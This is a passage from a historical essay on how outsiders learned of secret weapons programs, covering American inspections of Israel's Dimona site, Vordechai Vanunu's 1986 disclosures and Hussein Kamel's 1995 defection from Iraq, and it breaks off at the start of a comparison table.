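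The three scientists who went in January 1964 had a little longer, spending more than eleven hours at Dimona, according to their *U.S. Inspection Team Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964). The visit ended after dark, and they examined some buildings by flashlight. Their hosts allowed no photographs. The site's director, Manes Pratt, would not give them a copy of the map on his wall, but nobody stopped one of them from drawing it, and an Israeli official laughed and pointed out that the map's north was slightly off.

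The visitors had come to look for reprocessing. The Israelis showed them a concrete cell meant for a small pilot plant and said that rising costs had delayed the plant indefinitely. They added that France had supplied 150 grams of plutonium for experiments, so they had no immediate need to make their own. It was a good cover story because the Israelis admitted an interest in reprocessing while making the work look small, expensive and postponed.

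The April 1966 team was more thorough. Its members checked records and counted pieces of uranium around the site. They found 40.98 tonnes, and Dimona's books showed that it had received 40.96. The room for the pilot plant now held air filters. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) calls deliberate deception by the Israelis unlikely. But the count could not rule out uranium missing from the books, and the inspectors were worried about 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina. Everyone they asked at Dimona claimed to know nothing about it. The inspectors realized that the Israelis could run this uranium through the reactor between visits without being caught.

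Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They had to hide the underground plant and disguise parts of the site above ground so that the reactor appeared to be used as they claimed. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes this as a full deception campaign, in which staff also told the Americans that the spent fuel would probably go back to France, though none ever did.

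Early in 1967, Israeli sources gave the American embassy in Tel Aviv an account closer to the truth, claiming that a separation plant at Dimona was finished or nearly so and that Israel could assemble a weapon within six to eight weeks. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, could neither prove nor disprove that the plant existed, but he considered it plausible. In *Nuclear Developments* (1967), he noted that some of the likely sources were professors campaigning against Israeli nuclear weapons, who might have colleagues or relatives at Dimona. He doubted the six-to-eight-week estimate and thought that only another inspection could settle whether the plant existed.

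The next team arrived six weeks later and wrongly concluded that Dimona had no reprocessing plant. The team asked to wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, the method that later exposed plutonium work in North Korea. Their hosts refused because the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. When the team asked about Saint-Gobain by name, the hosts denied that the company was doing any reprocessing work. The team's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) stated flatly that no reprocessing plant was "in existence or under construction". About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices with plutonium from Dimona.

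These visitors had cordial hosts and were freer to choose which rooms they saw than the team that toured Biopreparat's institutes in 1991. But they had no one like Pasechnik to tell them which building to ask about. Secondhand information from Israelis who disliked the program was more accurate than the findings of the qualified scientists who visited, but the visit carried more weight.

### What Washington had concluded by 1986

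Historians often date the American discovery that Israel had the bomb to 1968, on thin evidence. Carl Duckett, a former CIA deputy director, testified in 1978 that the agency had drafted an estimate that Israel had nuclear weapons. It drew on the views of the physicist Edward Teller, who had contacts among Israeli scientists and called his own view "conjecture". Duckett said that the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told him not to publish the estimate, and that President Johnson then told Helms not to inform even the secretaries of state and defense. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, nobody has found such an estimate. A White House cover note in the National Security Archive's *Miscellaneous Documents*, probably from the summer of 1968, does refer to highly sensitive material on Israel's nuclear weapons, but that material is still unavailable. Duckett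 may well have been right, but his testimony is weak support for a firm date.

The surviving documents show a more gradual change. In October 1968 State Department officials wrote that Israel had taken steps to shorten the time it would need to build a deliverable weapon. By September 1969 they told President Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) includes both papers. It also includes complaints from the scientists who made the final visit in July 1969 that the Israelis had restricted them and that their own government was unwilling to support a real inspection.

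In August 1974, American analysts wrote in the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74*, "We believe that Israel already has produced nuclear weapons." They cited Israel's uranium purchases, some of them clandestine, its ambiguous work on enrichment, and its costly missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. The body of the estimate, which the National Security Archive has also posted, refers to "a small number of fission weapons". The analysts admitted that they could not prove their conclusion beyond a shadow of a doubt, in a passage that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. Their published reasons do not include the plant at Dimona, but censors removed parts of the text.

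The estimate was top secret. When a congressman asked in 1975 what the State Department knew, officials there would not state a conclusion as strong as the CIA's, partly because they feared the reaction in the Middle East if the answer leaked.

The public had still learned a good deal. In a poll taken about a decade before Vanunu's disclosures, cited by the Middle East research group MERIP, 62 percent of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb. Researchers in Stockholm reported in 1979 that Israel had built a pilot reprocessing plant from French blueprints. In 1981 CIA analysts reportedly told a congressional committee, in secret, that Israel had 10 to 20 weapons. In 1982 the French journalist Pierre Péan published a book on France's help with both the reactor and the reprocessing plant. In 1985 Leonard Spector, an American specialist on the spread of nuclear weapons, estimated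 that Israel had 20 to 25 bombs and was adding one or two a year.

An attentive reader in 1985 could therefore have known about the reactor, the French plant and about two dozen bombs, but nearly all of this information came from unnamed officials and informed guesses.

### What Vanunu brought to London

Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona from November 1976 until autumn 1985, when management laid him off along with about 180 others. He had become disillusioned with the work, and security staff were uneasy about his contacts with Arab students at the university where he was studying philosophy. On two consecutive nights in September 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 color photographs. He left Israel in January 1986 with the film and his notes.

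The photographs showed control rooms and model bomb components in Machon 2, the underground plant. The notes probably mattered more, because Vanunu could go through the plant unit by unit and explain what each did and how much liquid flowed through it. In Unit 14, for example, staff concentrated a solution until each liter held 450 grams of uranium and about 175 milligrams of plutonium, then sent it to Unit 15. The *Sunday Times* used his account to prepare a large cutaway drawing of all six floors.

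He also described work that suggested Israel had more than the small stock of simple bombs it was usually thought to have. Since 1977 Dimona had run a pilot plant for lithium-6, a form of lithium that produces tritium inside a reactor. Tritium is a gas that increases the power of a fission bomb. Lithium-6 can also fuel a thermonuclear weapon, which is powerful enough to destroy a large city. In 1974 American analysts had written only of fission weapons. The *Sunday Times* concluded that Israel had "almost certainly" begun making thermonuclear ones.

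Vanunu had weaker evidence for his claim that Israel was enriching uranium at Dimona with centrifuges and lasers, because he had no access to the areas involved and could give no details. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, find the claim believable because Israel had shown an interest in both methods, but they know of no public evidence that a production plant existed.

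### From 40 kilograms a year to 200 bombs

The best-known numbers in the story are 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, ten bombs a year, and a total of 100 to 200 bombs. The 40 kilograms can be worked out from what Vanunu said about the plutonium "buttons", small lumps of metal that the plant turned out. He said that staff made nine a week, each weighing 130 grams, and that the plant ran for eight months a year, or about 34.6 weeks:

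9 buttons × 130 grams × 34.6 weeks ≈ 40 kilograms a year

At ten bombs a year, each bomb would contain four kilograms of plutonium. Israel would have needed ten years to build 100 bombs at that rate and twenty to build 200. The newspaper reported that the factory had been making warheads for twenty years, so the upper figure of 200 holds only if the plant had worked from the beginning at the pace Vanunu saw near the end of that period, and if nearly all of the plutonium went into new weapons.

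Vanunu's own notes also support a much lower rate. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin started with the liquid in Unit 14. He had given a flow of 20.9 liters an hour, and the plant ran day and night for 242 days a year:

0.175 grams per liter × 20.9 liters per hour × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21 kilograms a year

They rounded this down to 20 to allow for interruptions, which gives about five bombs a year at four kilograms each.

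Vanunu had thus given two figures, one twice the other. Both may have been accurate. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that some of the buttons contained plutonium that Israel was taking out of older weapons and recasting for better designs. A technician could not have told which ones. They concede that Vanunu also mentioned flows of up to 35 liters an hour, which would bring the total back to about 35 kilograms if the plant had sustained them all year.

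Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin reject the figure of 40 kilograms a year mainly because of the reactor power it would require. A reactor like Dimona's makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so it would need to run at about 150 megawatts for 270 days a year to make 40 kilograms. The *Sunday Times* reported that Israel had probably raised the power from 26 megawatts to 150, but somebody seems to have calculated that number from the plutonium figure. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think 86 megawatts is more realistic. Even that assumes cooling improvements that satellites couldn't see, because images from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers.

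Another detail supports the lower figure. Vanunu said that the fuel rods were two inches (5.08 centimeters) thick, while American visitors in 1961 recorded 3.56 centimeters. Rods of the thickness he gave would have doubled the uranium in the reactor to about 17 tonnes. The flow rates, together with his statement that fuel stayed in for three months, also imply about 17 tonnes. He would have needed to know reactor physics very well to invent numbers that agreed like this.

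Even at half the annual rate, Israel would have had enough plutonium by the end of 1986 for 97 bombs of four kilograms, or 78 of five. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume 10 kilograms a year until 1970 and 20 after that, which adds up to 390 kilograms. This total may be slightly too high, since they count full production from 1964, when the reactor was still being tested. The bomb counts are also upper limits, because a country need not turn all its plutonium into weapons. They estimate that Israel had made about 830 kilograms by 2020, enough for 150 to 190 warheads, but they cite an independent estimate of only 80 to 85 in the arsenal.

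So the *Sunday Times* estimate was probably too high at the top of its range and perhaps a little high at the bottom. Even so, Vanunu's evidence suggested that Israel had material for three or four times as many bombs as Spector had estimated a year earlier.

### How the *Sunday Times* tested him

The newspaper had good reason to be careful, because it had recently published supposed diaries of Adolf Hitler that turned out to be forgeries, and this story also depended on a stranger with remarkable documents. Its reporter Peter Hounam flew to Australia, where Vanunu was living, and spent two weeks checking Vanunu's information before bringing him to London.

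The paper then asked Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked at Britain's weapons laboratory, to interview Vanunu and look for scientific flaws. Barnaby found him "totally convincing". Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer who had run the Pentagon's atomic test program, studied the photographs and a transcript in the week before publication. According to *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), Taylor said there should no longer be any doubt that Israel had been a fully fledged nuclear weapons state for at least a decade. Other scientists in Britain's nuclear industry, speaking on condition of anonymity, agreed. Israel would not comment on the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona.

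Israeli agents abducted Vanunu a few days before the story was due to run, but the newspaper knew only that he had disappeared. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls that senior colleagues at an editorial conference on 4 October argued for delaying or dropping the story. The political columnist Peter Jenkins was sure it was a hoax. Hounam argued that the disappearance made the story more credible, and the editor, Andrew Neil, decided to publish the next day.

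These checks gave good evidence that Vanunu had worked in a real reprocessing plant and understood it, but weaker evidence of how much plutonium it produced. Barnaby told the newspaper that the flow rates confirmed Vanunu's quantities, yet the flow rate that Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin treat as normal gives only half as much. An interviewer could catch a false statement about chemistry much more easily than notice that Vanunu had honestly misunderstood where the plutonium came from.

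Stronger confirmation came a week after publication from Francis Perrin, who had no connection to Vanunu and had headed France's atomic energy commission from 1951 to 1970. He told the *Sunday Times* that France had built the underground plutonium plant as well as the reactor. Perrin could not vouch for what Israel had done there since, but he confirmed the existence of the plant, which Americans had failed to discover in eight visits.

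### What changed afterward

Specialists changed their minds quickly. Taylor considered the program much more advanced than any earlier report he knew of had suggested. Spector, who had written of two dozen simple bombs, now said the Israelis had "a whole strategic system in place". Thirty-five years later, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin still had to base much of their analysis on Vanunu's notes, because the Israeli government has released almost nothing about the site.

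Policy hardly changed after Vanunu's disclosures. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and no American president has publicly acknowledged that Israel has them. The Dimona reactor was still running in 2021.

The American government had settled its position long before Vanunu spoke, and that position did not depend on whether Israel had 20 bombs or 100. Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir in September 1969. No written record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test a weapon, declare one or make the program visible. The White House then stopped pressing Israel and ended the visits to Dimona. Silence also had practical advantages. Geronik (2018) points out that American law requires sanctions against any country that acquires nuclear weapons, while Israel receives more American aid than any other country. In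 Geronik's view, ignoring the weapons lets the United States stay committed to Israel's security without signing a formal pact.

Pasechnik's information was useful to the governments that received it because it was about an adversary that was violating a treaty. Vanunu's was awkward for the United States, the one foreign government with real influence over Israel. Hounam later wrote that the paper was accusing Israel of flouting the rules on nuclear proliferation, but Israel was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had told Washington in February 1970 that it did not intend to sign. Its leaders had instead broken their word to two American presidents. The American visits had ended years before Vanunu started work in 1976, and no international inspectors had the right to enter the building he photographed.

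## What did Hussein Kamel's defection reveal about Iraq's weapons?

Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995 led Iraq to admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins, and to hand over more than half a million pages of records. Nearly all of this information came from the Iraqi government, which expected Kamel to talk and made its first admissions before UN inspectors had interviewed him. On 1 July, before he defected, the inspectors had already got Iraq to concede that it had produced biological agents for war. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but American and British leaders left that out when they cited him before the 2003 invasion.

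### How inspectors cleared Al Hakam

Unlike Israel, Iraq had to let foreign inspectors into any site they named. Al Hakam, the germ factory that allied bombers had missed in 1991, still passed its first inspections too. Iraq said the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes, and had never been involved in germ warfare. UNSCOM inspected it in 1991 or 1992 as one of several supposedly civilian sites, according to the United Nations (2003).

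In April 1994 a team of 21 people visited 30 sites and again misjudged Al Hakam, concluding that Iraq could not use the plant for biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, the sealed rooms and filtered air that stop dangerous germs from escaping. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) describes the visits, drawing on the account of Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official. The team also cleared the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura, where Iraq later admitted making about 5,400 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin between November 1990 and mid-January 1991. It reported that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities, apart from technical oversights. According to Trevan, this infuriated some of the team's members and UNSCOM's biological weapons analysts.

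Trade records later suggested another reason for the missing containment. Export records that Ekéus requested from UN member states showed that Iraq had ordered a powerful ventilator of the kind the French and the Russians said a germ weapons plant at Al Hakam would need. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* describes how inspectors followed project code names through a series of interviews and established that the ventilator was meant for Al Hakam but had not been installed. The team of April 1994 had mistakenly judged the plant harmless because it was unfinished.

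### The growth media

UNSCOM's analysts reviewed the biological evidence again that autumn and tried to draw up a material balance, which compares everything a country is known to have acquired with what inspectors can find or explain. The review strengthened their suspicion of Al Hakam, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. In December they wrote to a handful of governments to ask about sales to Iraq. Israel sent copies of records covering ten tons of the growth media that Oxoid had sold to Iraq, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency.

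UNSCOM set out its case in an April 1995 report (United Nations, 1995). By UNSCOM's count, Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories, which use small amounts to identify infections. But Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, though the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Hospitals normally get media in packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. They lacked the types that hospitals used most and included types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

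Inspectors found about 22 tons of the media still in storage. Iraqi officials said they had sent the other 17 tons to hospitals around the country, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. By their account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. They had earlier produced documents to show that the Ministry of Health had received the media, then admitted they had "recreated" them.

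Other purchases also suggested a biological weapons program. Iraq had bought a spray dryer that could turn a bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 microns, a size suited to spreading germs through the air but not associated with the biopesticide Iraq said it was making. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains known to suit weapons, though Iraq flatly denied this. At Al Hakam, the building that supposedly housed animals for feeding had elaborate air filters, and UNSCOM had information that Iraq had ordered similar filters for a laboratory building there. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of that building, Iraqi officials said the page had been lost.

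UNSCOM's report was fairly cautious, citing a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these items to make biological weapons agents and had used some of them for that purpose. The evidence was circumstantial, but Iraq had no innocent explanation that fitted the quantities. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Ekéus later said he was able to make the report because of the work of UNSCOM's scientists, including David Kelly, who had visited the Biopreparat sites.

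### The admission of 1 July

In March 1995 Iraq was still declaring that it had only ever had a small defensive biological research program with ten staff. When Ekéus went to Baghdad at the end of May, Iraqi officials refused even to meet the biological experts he brought with him. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, instead offered a bargain. UNSCOM would declare the chemical and missile files closed, and the IAEA would do the same for the nuclear file. If Iraq then thought the Security Council was likely to lift sanctions, it would deal with the biological question in late June.

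UNSCOM's next report, in June, gave Aziz part of what he wanted by telling the Council that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was complete. On 30 June he told Ekéus that his government had found enough in the report to go ahead. The next day, in a short oral presentation, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons program from April 1986 to September 1990 and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it denied having put them into weapons. These details come from the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's October 1995 report and is the best source for the dates that follow.

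UNSCOM's chronology attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". The growth media had made Iraq's denials very hard to sustain. But Iraq had known since April what evidence UNSCOM had, and it made the admission just after receiving a report that brought the end of sanctions closer. Iraq probably made the admission because of the inspectors' evidence and timed it for 1 July because of the bargaining over sanctions.

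The inspectors did not accept that Iraq had brewed these agents and then left them in tanks. Smithson, writing for the books blog Page 99 Test (2011), says they told the Iraqis that this account made no sense, and Ekéus told the Security Council the same. In late July an UNSCOM team went to Baghdad to read Iraq's draft of a full written declaration. The team noticed that the information left out of the draft would have revealed either filled weapons or a connection with the military. It also suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to make it look as if the missing growth media had been used. The team strongly advised Iraq not to submit the declaration, but Iraq gave it to Ekéus on 4 August without correcting these faults.

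By then Iraq was also threatening to end the inspections. Saddam Hussein announced on 17 July that Iraq would stop cooperating with the Security Council unless the Council made progress toward lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister later set a deadline of 31 August. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz repeated the threat to Ekéus in Baghdad on 5 August and asked him to pass it on.

### The two weeks after Kamel left

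Ekéus reached New York on 7 August. Kamel left Baghdad the same day and arrived in Amman, the Jordanian capital, on the 8th. Ekéus delivered the ultimatum to the Security Council on the 10th. On the 13th General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, wrote to invite Ekéus back. Rashid claimed that Kamel had ordered Iraqi technicians to hide important information from the inspectors and not to tell Rashid or Aziz about it. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline.

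On the evening of 17 August, Iraqi officials told Ekéus to disregard the declaration they had given him thirteen days earlier. They now said that Iraq had begun filling weapons on a large scale in December 1990. It had filled 100 bombs with botulinum toxin, 50 with anthrax and 16 with aflatoxin, a poison from moldy grain that causes liver cancer. It had also filled 25 warheads for the Al Hussein, its longer-range version of the Soviet Scud missile. Thirteen of these held botulinum toxin, ten held anthrax and two held aflatoxin. Iraq had sent the weapons to four locations in early January 1991 and kept them there throughout the Gulf War.

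According to this new account, Iraq had made at least 19,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 liters of concentrated anthrax. UNSCOM warned that these figures came entirely from Iraq and that it could not vouch for them. Iraq later changed some of them, and by 1999 it put the number of filled bombs at 157.

Over the next two days Iraq admitted that it had built its own engines for Scud-type missiles, which undermined UNSCOM's count of the missiles. In 1992 Iraq had claimed that it secretly destroyed 89 of them in 1991, but the true number was 83. It had apparently added six to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to make its own missiles. By the end of September, inspectors had also learned of designs for missiles with a range of up to 3,000 kilometers, a missile meant to carry a nuclear device, and three flight tests of chemical warheads.

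### The chicken farm

On 20 August, his last day in Baghdad, Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had not given him a single document to check any of this against. Shortly afterward, General Amer contacted him and asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Amer said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus and his team found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes, photographs and some banned missile parts. The documents ran to well over half a million pages. Most were about the nuclear program, but many concerned chemical, biological and missile work.

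Iraq presented the farm as proof that Kamel had been hiding things from his own government. UNSCOM soon had evidence against this. Iraqi officials admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents and give them to the state's special security organizations. Until then, Iraq had claimed that it had destroyed all such papers. Two days after UN inspectors found the boxes, Kamel spoke to them in Amman and dismissed the story that he had hidden documents at his farm as one of "three jokes" about him. Baghdad kept to its version. In *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, Al-Saadi (1998), an adviser to the Iraqi presidency, still blamed Kamel and some other individuals for keeping documents and materials that the government had not known about.

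The farm documents did most to change what UNSCOM knew about VX, an extremely toxic nerve agent. In March 1995 Iraq had declared that it worked on VX only from April 1987 to September 1988, made it only in the laboratory, and gave up because the product was poor and unstable. The documents showed that the program had started by May 1985 and continued until December 1990. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale and had solved the problem of storing it. Iraqi officials did not concede that the program was much larger than declared until inspectors confronted them with the documents. They also admitted making 65 tonnes of choline, a chemical that Iraq could use only to make VX. That was enough for about 90 tonnes of VX. In October UNSCOM could not rule out that some VX still existed.

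Iraq had clearly withheld some documents. UNSCOM found that the boxes contained nothing from the headquarters of the state corporation that ran weapons production, or from the Ministry of Defense archives. Barton Gellman, who covered the inspections for the *Washington Post*, said in Frontline's *a defector's revelations* that the biological papers all described research and none described putting germs into weapons. He thought Iraq usually withheld the most important information on each subject.

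### What Kamel told the inspectors

Ekéus stopped in Amman on his way home and met Kamel there on the evening of 22 August, five days after Iraq admitted filling the biological weapons and two days after the visit to the farm. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM went with him, and someone from the Jordanian royal court interpreted. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) is Smidovich's 15-page record of the conversation, which lasted about three hours.

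On biological weapons, Kamel mostly confirmed what the inspectors put to him. Ekéus explained a diagram of the program and asked whether there had been any missile warheads, and Kamel said there had been a few. When Ekéus suggested 25, the number he had just heard in Baghdad, Kamel said yes. This is weak corroboration, because Kamel may have remembered the number or may have just agreed with it. He was more useful when he supplied details himself. He described fiberglass bombs, named some of the people in charge, and said that most of the anthrax work was done at Daura, one of the plants the inspectors had cleared in 1994.

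Kamel revealed a few things that Baghdad had not yet disclosed. He described an engine design for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometers, about five weeks before Iraq disclosed missile designs with that range. He said that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two Scud launchers in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear program, and that staff had been told to take documents home. He also mentioned nuclear equipment that had been buried and then dug up at a new site called Sodash, which Zifferero had to ask him to explain.

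On other points, Kamel told the inspectors less than his former government did. He said that Iraq had stopped its VX program after the war with Iran ended in 1988, and that he did not remember any new production of chemical weapons before the Gulf War, though there might have been a little. The farm papers contradicted him. He thought there might have been one flight test of a chemical warhead, but Iraq admitted to three the following month.

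Kamel also disagreed with Baghdad about the nuclear program. Zifferero said the Iraqi government had told the IAEA about a crash project, ordered after August 1990, to make bombs from the uranium fuel for Iraq's French and Russian research reactors. Kamel answered, "no, not true," and added that Iraq had decided to use the French uranium but did not have the centrifuges ready. He may have been quibbling about the word "crash", or may not have wanted to discuss a decision that reflected badly on him. Either way, inspectors who had only his account would have underestimated how hard Iraq had tried to build a bomb in those months.

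When Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, Kamel answered, "nothing remained." Later he said, "I ordered destruction of all chemical weapons," and added that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, missile and nuclear weapons. At one point he said the destruction happened after the inspectors began their visits, and he praised their influence, but shortly afterward he said it happened before they came.

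According to Kamel, Iraq had no banned weapons left but had kept some of the means to rebuild them. He said it still had blueprints and production molds for missiles, as well as nuclear designs on microfiche. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would hide launchers after destroying the missiles, Kamel replied that hiding them was the first step toward making missiles again.

### Why Baghdad told more than Kamel did

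UNSCOM had noticed that when Iraq was questioned about its missiles, it mostly gave new information only when it could see that the inspectors had already learned it from someone else. Kamel had run all the weapons programs, so once he was in Jordan, Iraqi officials had to assume that the inspectors would soon know about VX, the missile engines and the filled warheads. They could not know that he would get the history of VX wrong, or that he would talk at length about battles with Iran and how he had started making rubber boats for the army.

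Officials at the time distinguished Kamel's information from what Iraq disclosed after his defection. UNSCOM's October report has 116 paragraphs, many of them on Iraq's disclosures since August. It covers the meeting with Kamel in two sentences, and the second says only that the meeting produced useful information. David Davis, a British foreign office minister, made the same distinction in Parliament that month, referring to "useful information" from Kamel and then, separately, to Iraq's later release of large quantities of documents (Hansard, 1995).

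Many later accounts combine the two. Frontline's introduction to its interviews, for example, credits Kamel with describing the extent of the biological program and a far larger nuclear program than anyone had known of. In his UN interview, though, he added fairly little about biological weapons and disputed part of what Iraq had already admitted about its nuclear work. He may have told the CIA and British intelligence more when they questioned him.

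### Did the defection break the case?

Robin Wright, a journalist who covered the Middle East, told Frontline that Saddam appeared to be winning in 1995. She said many inspectors believed he had given up most of his weapons and were prepared to recommend accepting this, so the crisis might have ended if Kamel had not defected. Gellman said the farm documents went beyond the inspectors' worst fears.

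UNSCOM's own assessment, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), largely supports them. UNSCOM divided its history into the periods before and after Kamel's departure, and conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it in the first. It had to withdraw favorable conclusions it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

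Smithson credits the inspectors, who in her account found enough evidence to force the confession of 1 July. *Germ Gambits* (2011), a summary of her book by her research center, CNS, calls this a "spectacular verification feat". The Nation's *Whistleblower's Trill on Iraq* likewise argues that UNSCOM's scientists had already proven that the biological program existed, and it calls the version in which Kamel proved it the "simple story".

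The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. On biological weapons, the dates support Smithson. By 1 July the inspectors had worked out that Iraq had produced agents, and Iraq had confirmed the production and the role of Al Hakam. The inspectors had also inferred that Iraq had filled weapons with the agents, but they could not prove it. Given Iraq's false declaration of 4 August, there is little reason to think that it would soon have admitted filling weapons if Kamel had not defected.

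On chemical weapons and missiles, the dates support Wright. Two months before Kamel left, UNSCOM told the Security Council that it had most of what it needed in both areas. But it did not know how much VX Iraq had been able to make or that Iraq had built its own missile engines. Inspectors had found the biological program by comparing purchases with plausible uses, but this method had worked less well for VX. The farm papers showed that Iraq had omitted from its declarations at least $100 million of purchases for its main chemical weapons site.

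UNSCOM also had a motive for stressing its own detective work. In October 1995 it reported that its finances were "more precarious than ever" and that it had identified no funds for the following year. Richard Haass, then at the Brookings Institution, told Frontline that before the August defection some people had wanted to end the inspections because they thought nothing was left to find. The defection embarrassed the inspectors, but it also gave them a strong argument for continuing.

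### How officials cited Kamel before the 2003 war

Seven years later, the American and British governments cited Kamel in arguing for the invasion of Iraq. He had been killed in 1996 after returning to Baghdad. President Bush referred to him in a televised speech in October 2002, the week Congress was due to vote on authorizing war. Secretary of State Colin Powell used information from him at the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and Prime Minister Tony Blair cited him in the House of Commons later that month. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* (2003) lists all three occasions. According to FAIR, an American media watchdog, reporters and senior officials had for years used the story of his defection as proof that Iraq had amassed vast weapons stockpiles.

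The defection did expose large weapons programs and years of lying about them, but the programs dated from before 1991, and Kamel had said that the weapons no longer existed. The public learned this on 24 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion, when *Newsweek* published Barry's *The Defector's Secrets*, based on notes of the UN interview. The article reported that Kamel had told the CIA, British intelligence and the inspectors the same thing. It did not present his account as evidence that Iraq was innocent, and its subheading said that Iraq had not abandoned its ambitions. The CIA's spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue." Smidovich's notes, now public, show that Barry was right about the UN interview.

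*Newsweek* also reported that the inspectors had kept this part of the interview quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. The tactic was reasonable in 1995, because the inspectors could not yet confirm what Kamel had said. But it meant that for more than seven years the public heard about the weapons he had helped to expose but not about his claim that they were gone.

An official who knew of the claim had some reason to doubt it. Kamel had spent years hiding these programs, and his account of VX did not match Iraq's own documents. Iraq had also breached its obligations by destroying weapons in secret, so UNSCOM could not count how many were gone. In 1999 UNSCOM was still looking for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas that Iraq said it had lost. UNSCOM had recovered a dozen other mustard shells in 1997 and 1998, and the mustard in them was still at least 94 percent pure.

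Tim Dowse, who became head of Britain's intelligence assessments staff in 2003, told the Iraq Inquiry that there was "some doubt" whether Kamel was as well placed to know about the end of the chemical weapons as he was about the biological program. This is an odd reason, since Kamel said he had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed himself. Officials could fairly have told the public that Kamel claimed the weapons were gone and that the government did not believe him. Instead, they cited him on the size of the old arsenal without mentioning that claim, which gave a misleading impression of what he had said.

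Kamel's defection also affected how analysts read other evidence. Dowse said that Kamel had exposed a campaign of deception directed from the top, and that this "very much coloured our approach thereafter." The official Butler Report on British intelligence, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, found that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had changed its view of Iraq's biological program without any apparent basis in reliable new intelligence. The report listed the impact of the defection among the reasons, along with the missing growth media and Iraq's lack of cooperation. Analysts had learned in 1995 that Iraq could hide a great deal from inspectors, so later inspections that found nothing did little to reassure them.

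### What the searchers found

Kamel had been right on the point that mattered most in 2003, which was whether Iraq still had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found none after the invasion. An openDemocracy analysis of the group's first report concluded that if Iraq had still had any significant chemical stocks before the war, it must have made them before 1991. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq just before the invasion, told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that Iraq had itself destroyed a very large part of its weapons, without inviting the inspectors to watch.

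The searchers also learned that Iraq's confessions of 1995 had been incomplete. A former member of the biological program told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had made much more anthrax before the Gulf War than it ever declared, using some of the growth media it had reported as lost. Several people said that Al Hakam's work on biopesticides from 1991 to 1996 had been a cover for keeping its equipment and skills. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) found no direct evidence that Iraq had grown anthrax after 1991 with growth media it made itself, but nobody gave the group a good explanation for Al Hakam's advanced drying equipment. These findings are close to what Kamel had described in Amman, where he said that the weapons were gone but Iraq had kept some of the means of making them. Ekéus later read translations of Saddam's taped conversations with his senior staff and told UNA-UK, a British association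 that supports the UN, that they contained no plans to restart the programs.

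## How often are insiders the ones who expose a secret program?

Insiders have helped expose many secret weapons programs, but they were often not the first source and rarely the only one. Nobody can give a reliable percentage of programs that insiders helped expose, because programs that stayed secret are missing from every list and governments often conceal how they found the others. The seven nuclear cases below still give some idea of whether Pasechnik, Vanunu and Kamel were typical.

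| Program and year it came into the open | What first alerted outsiders | What brought it into the open | The insider's part |
|---|---|---|---|
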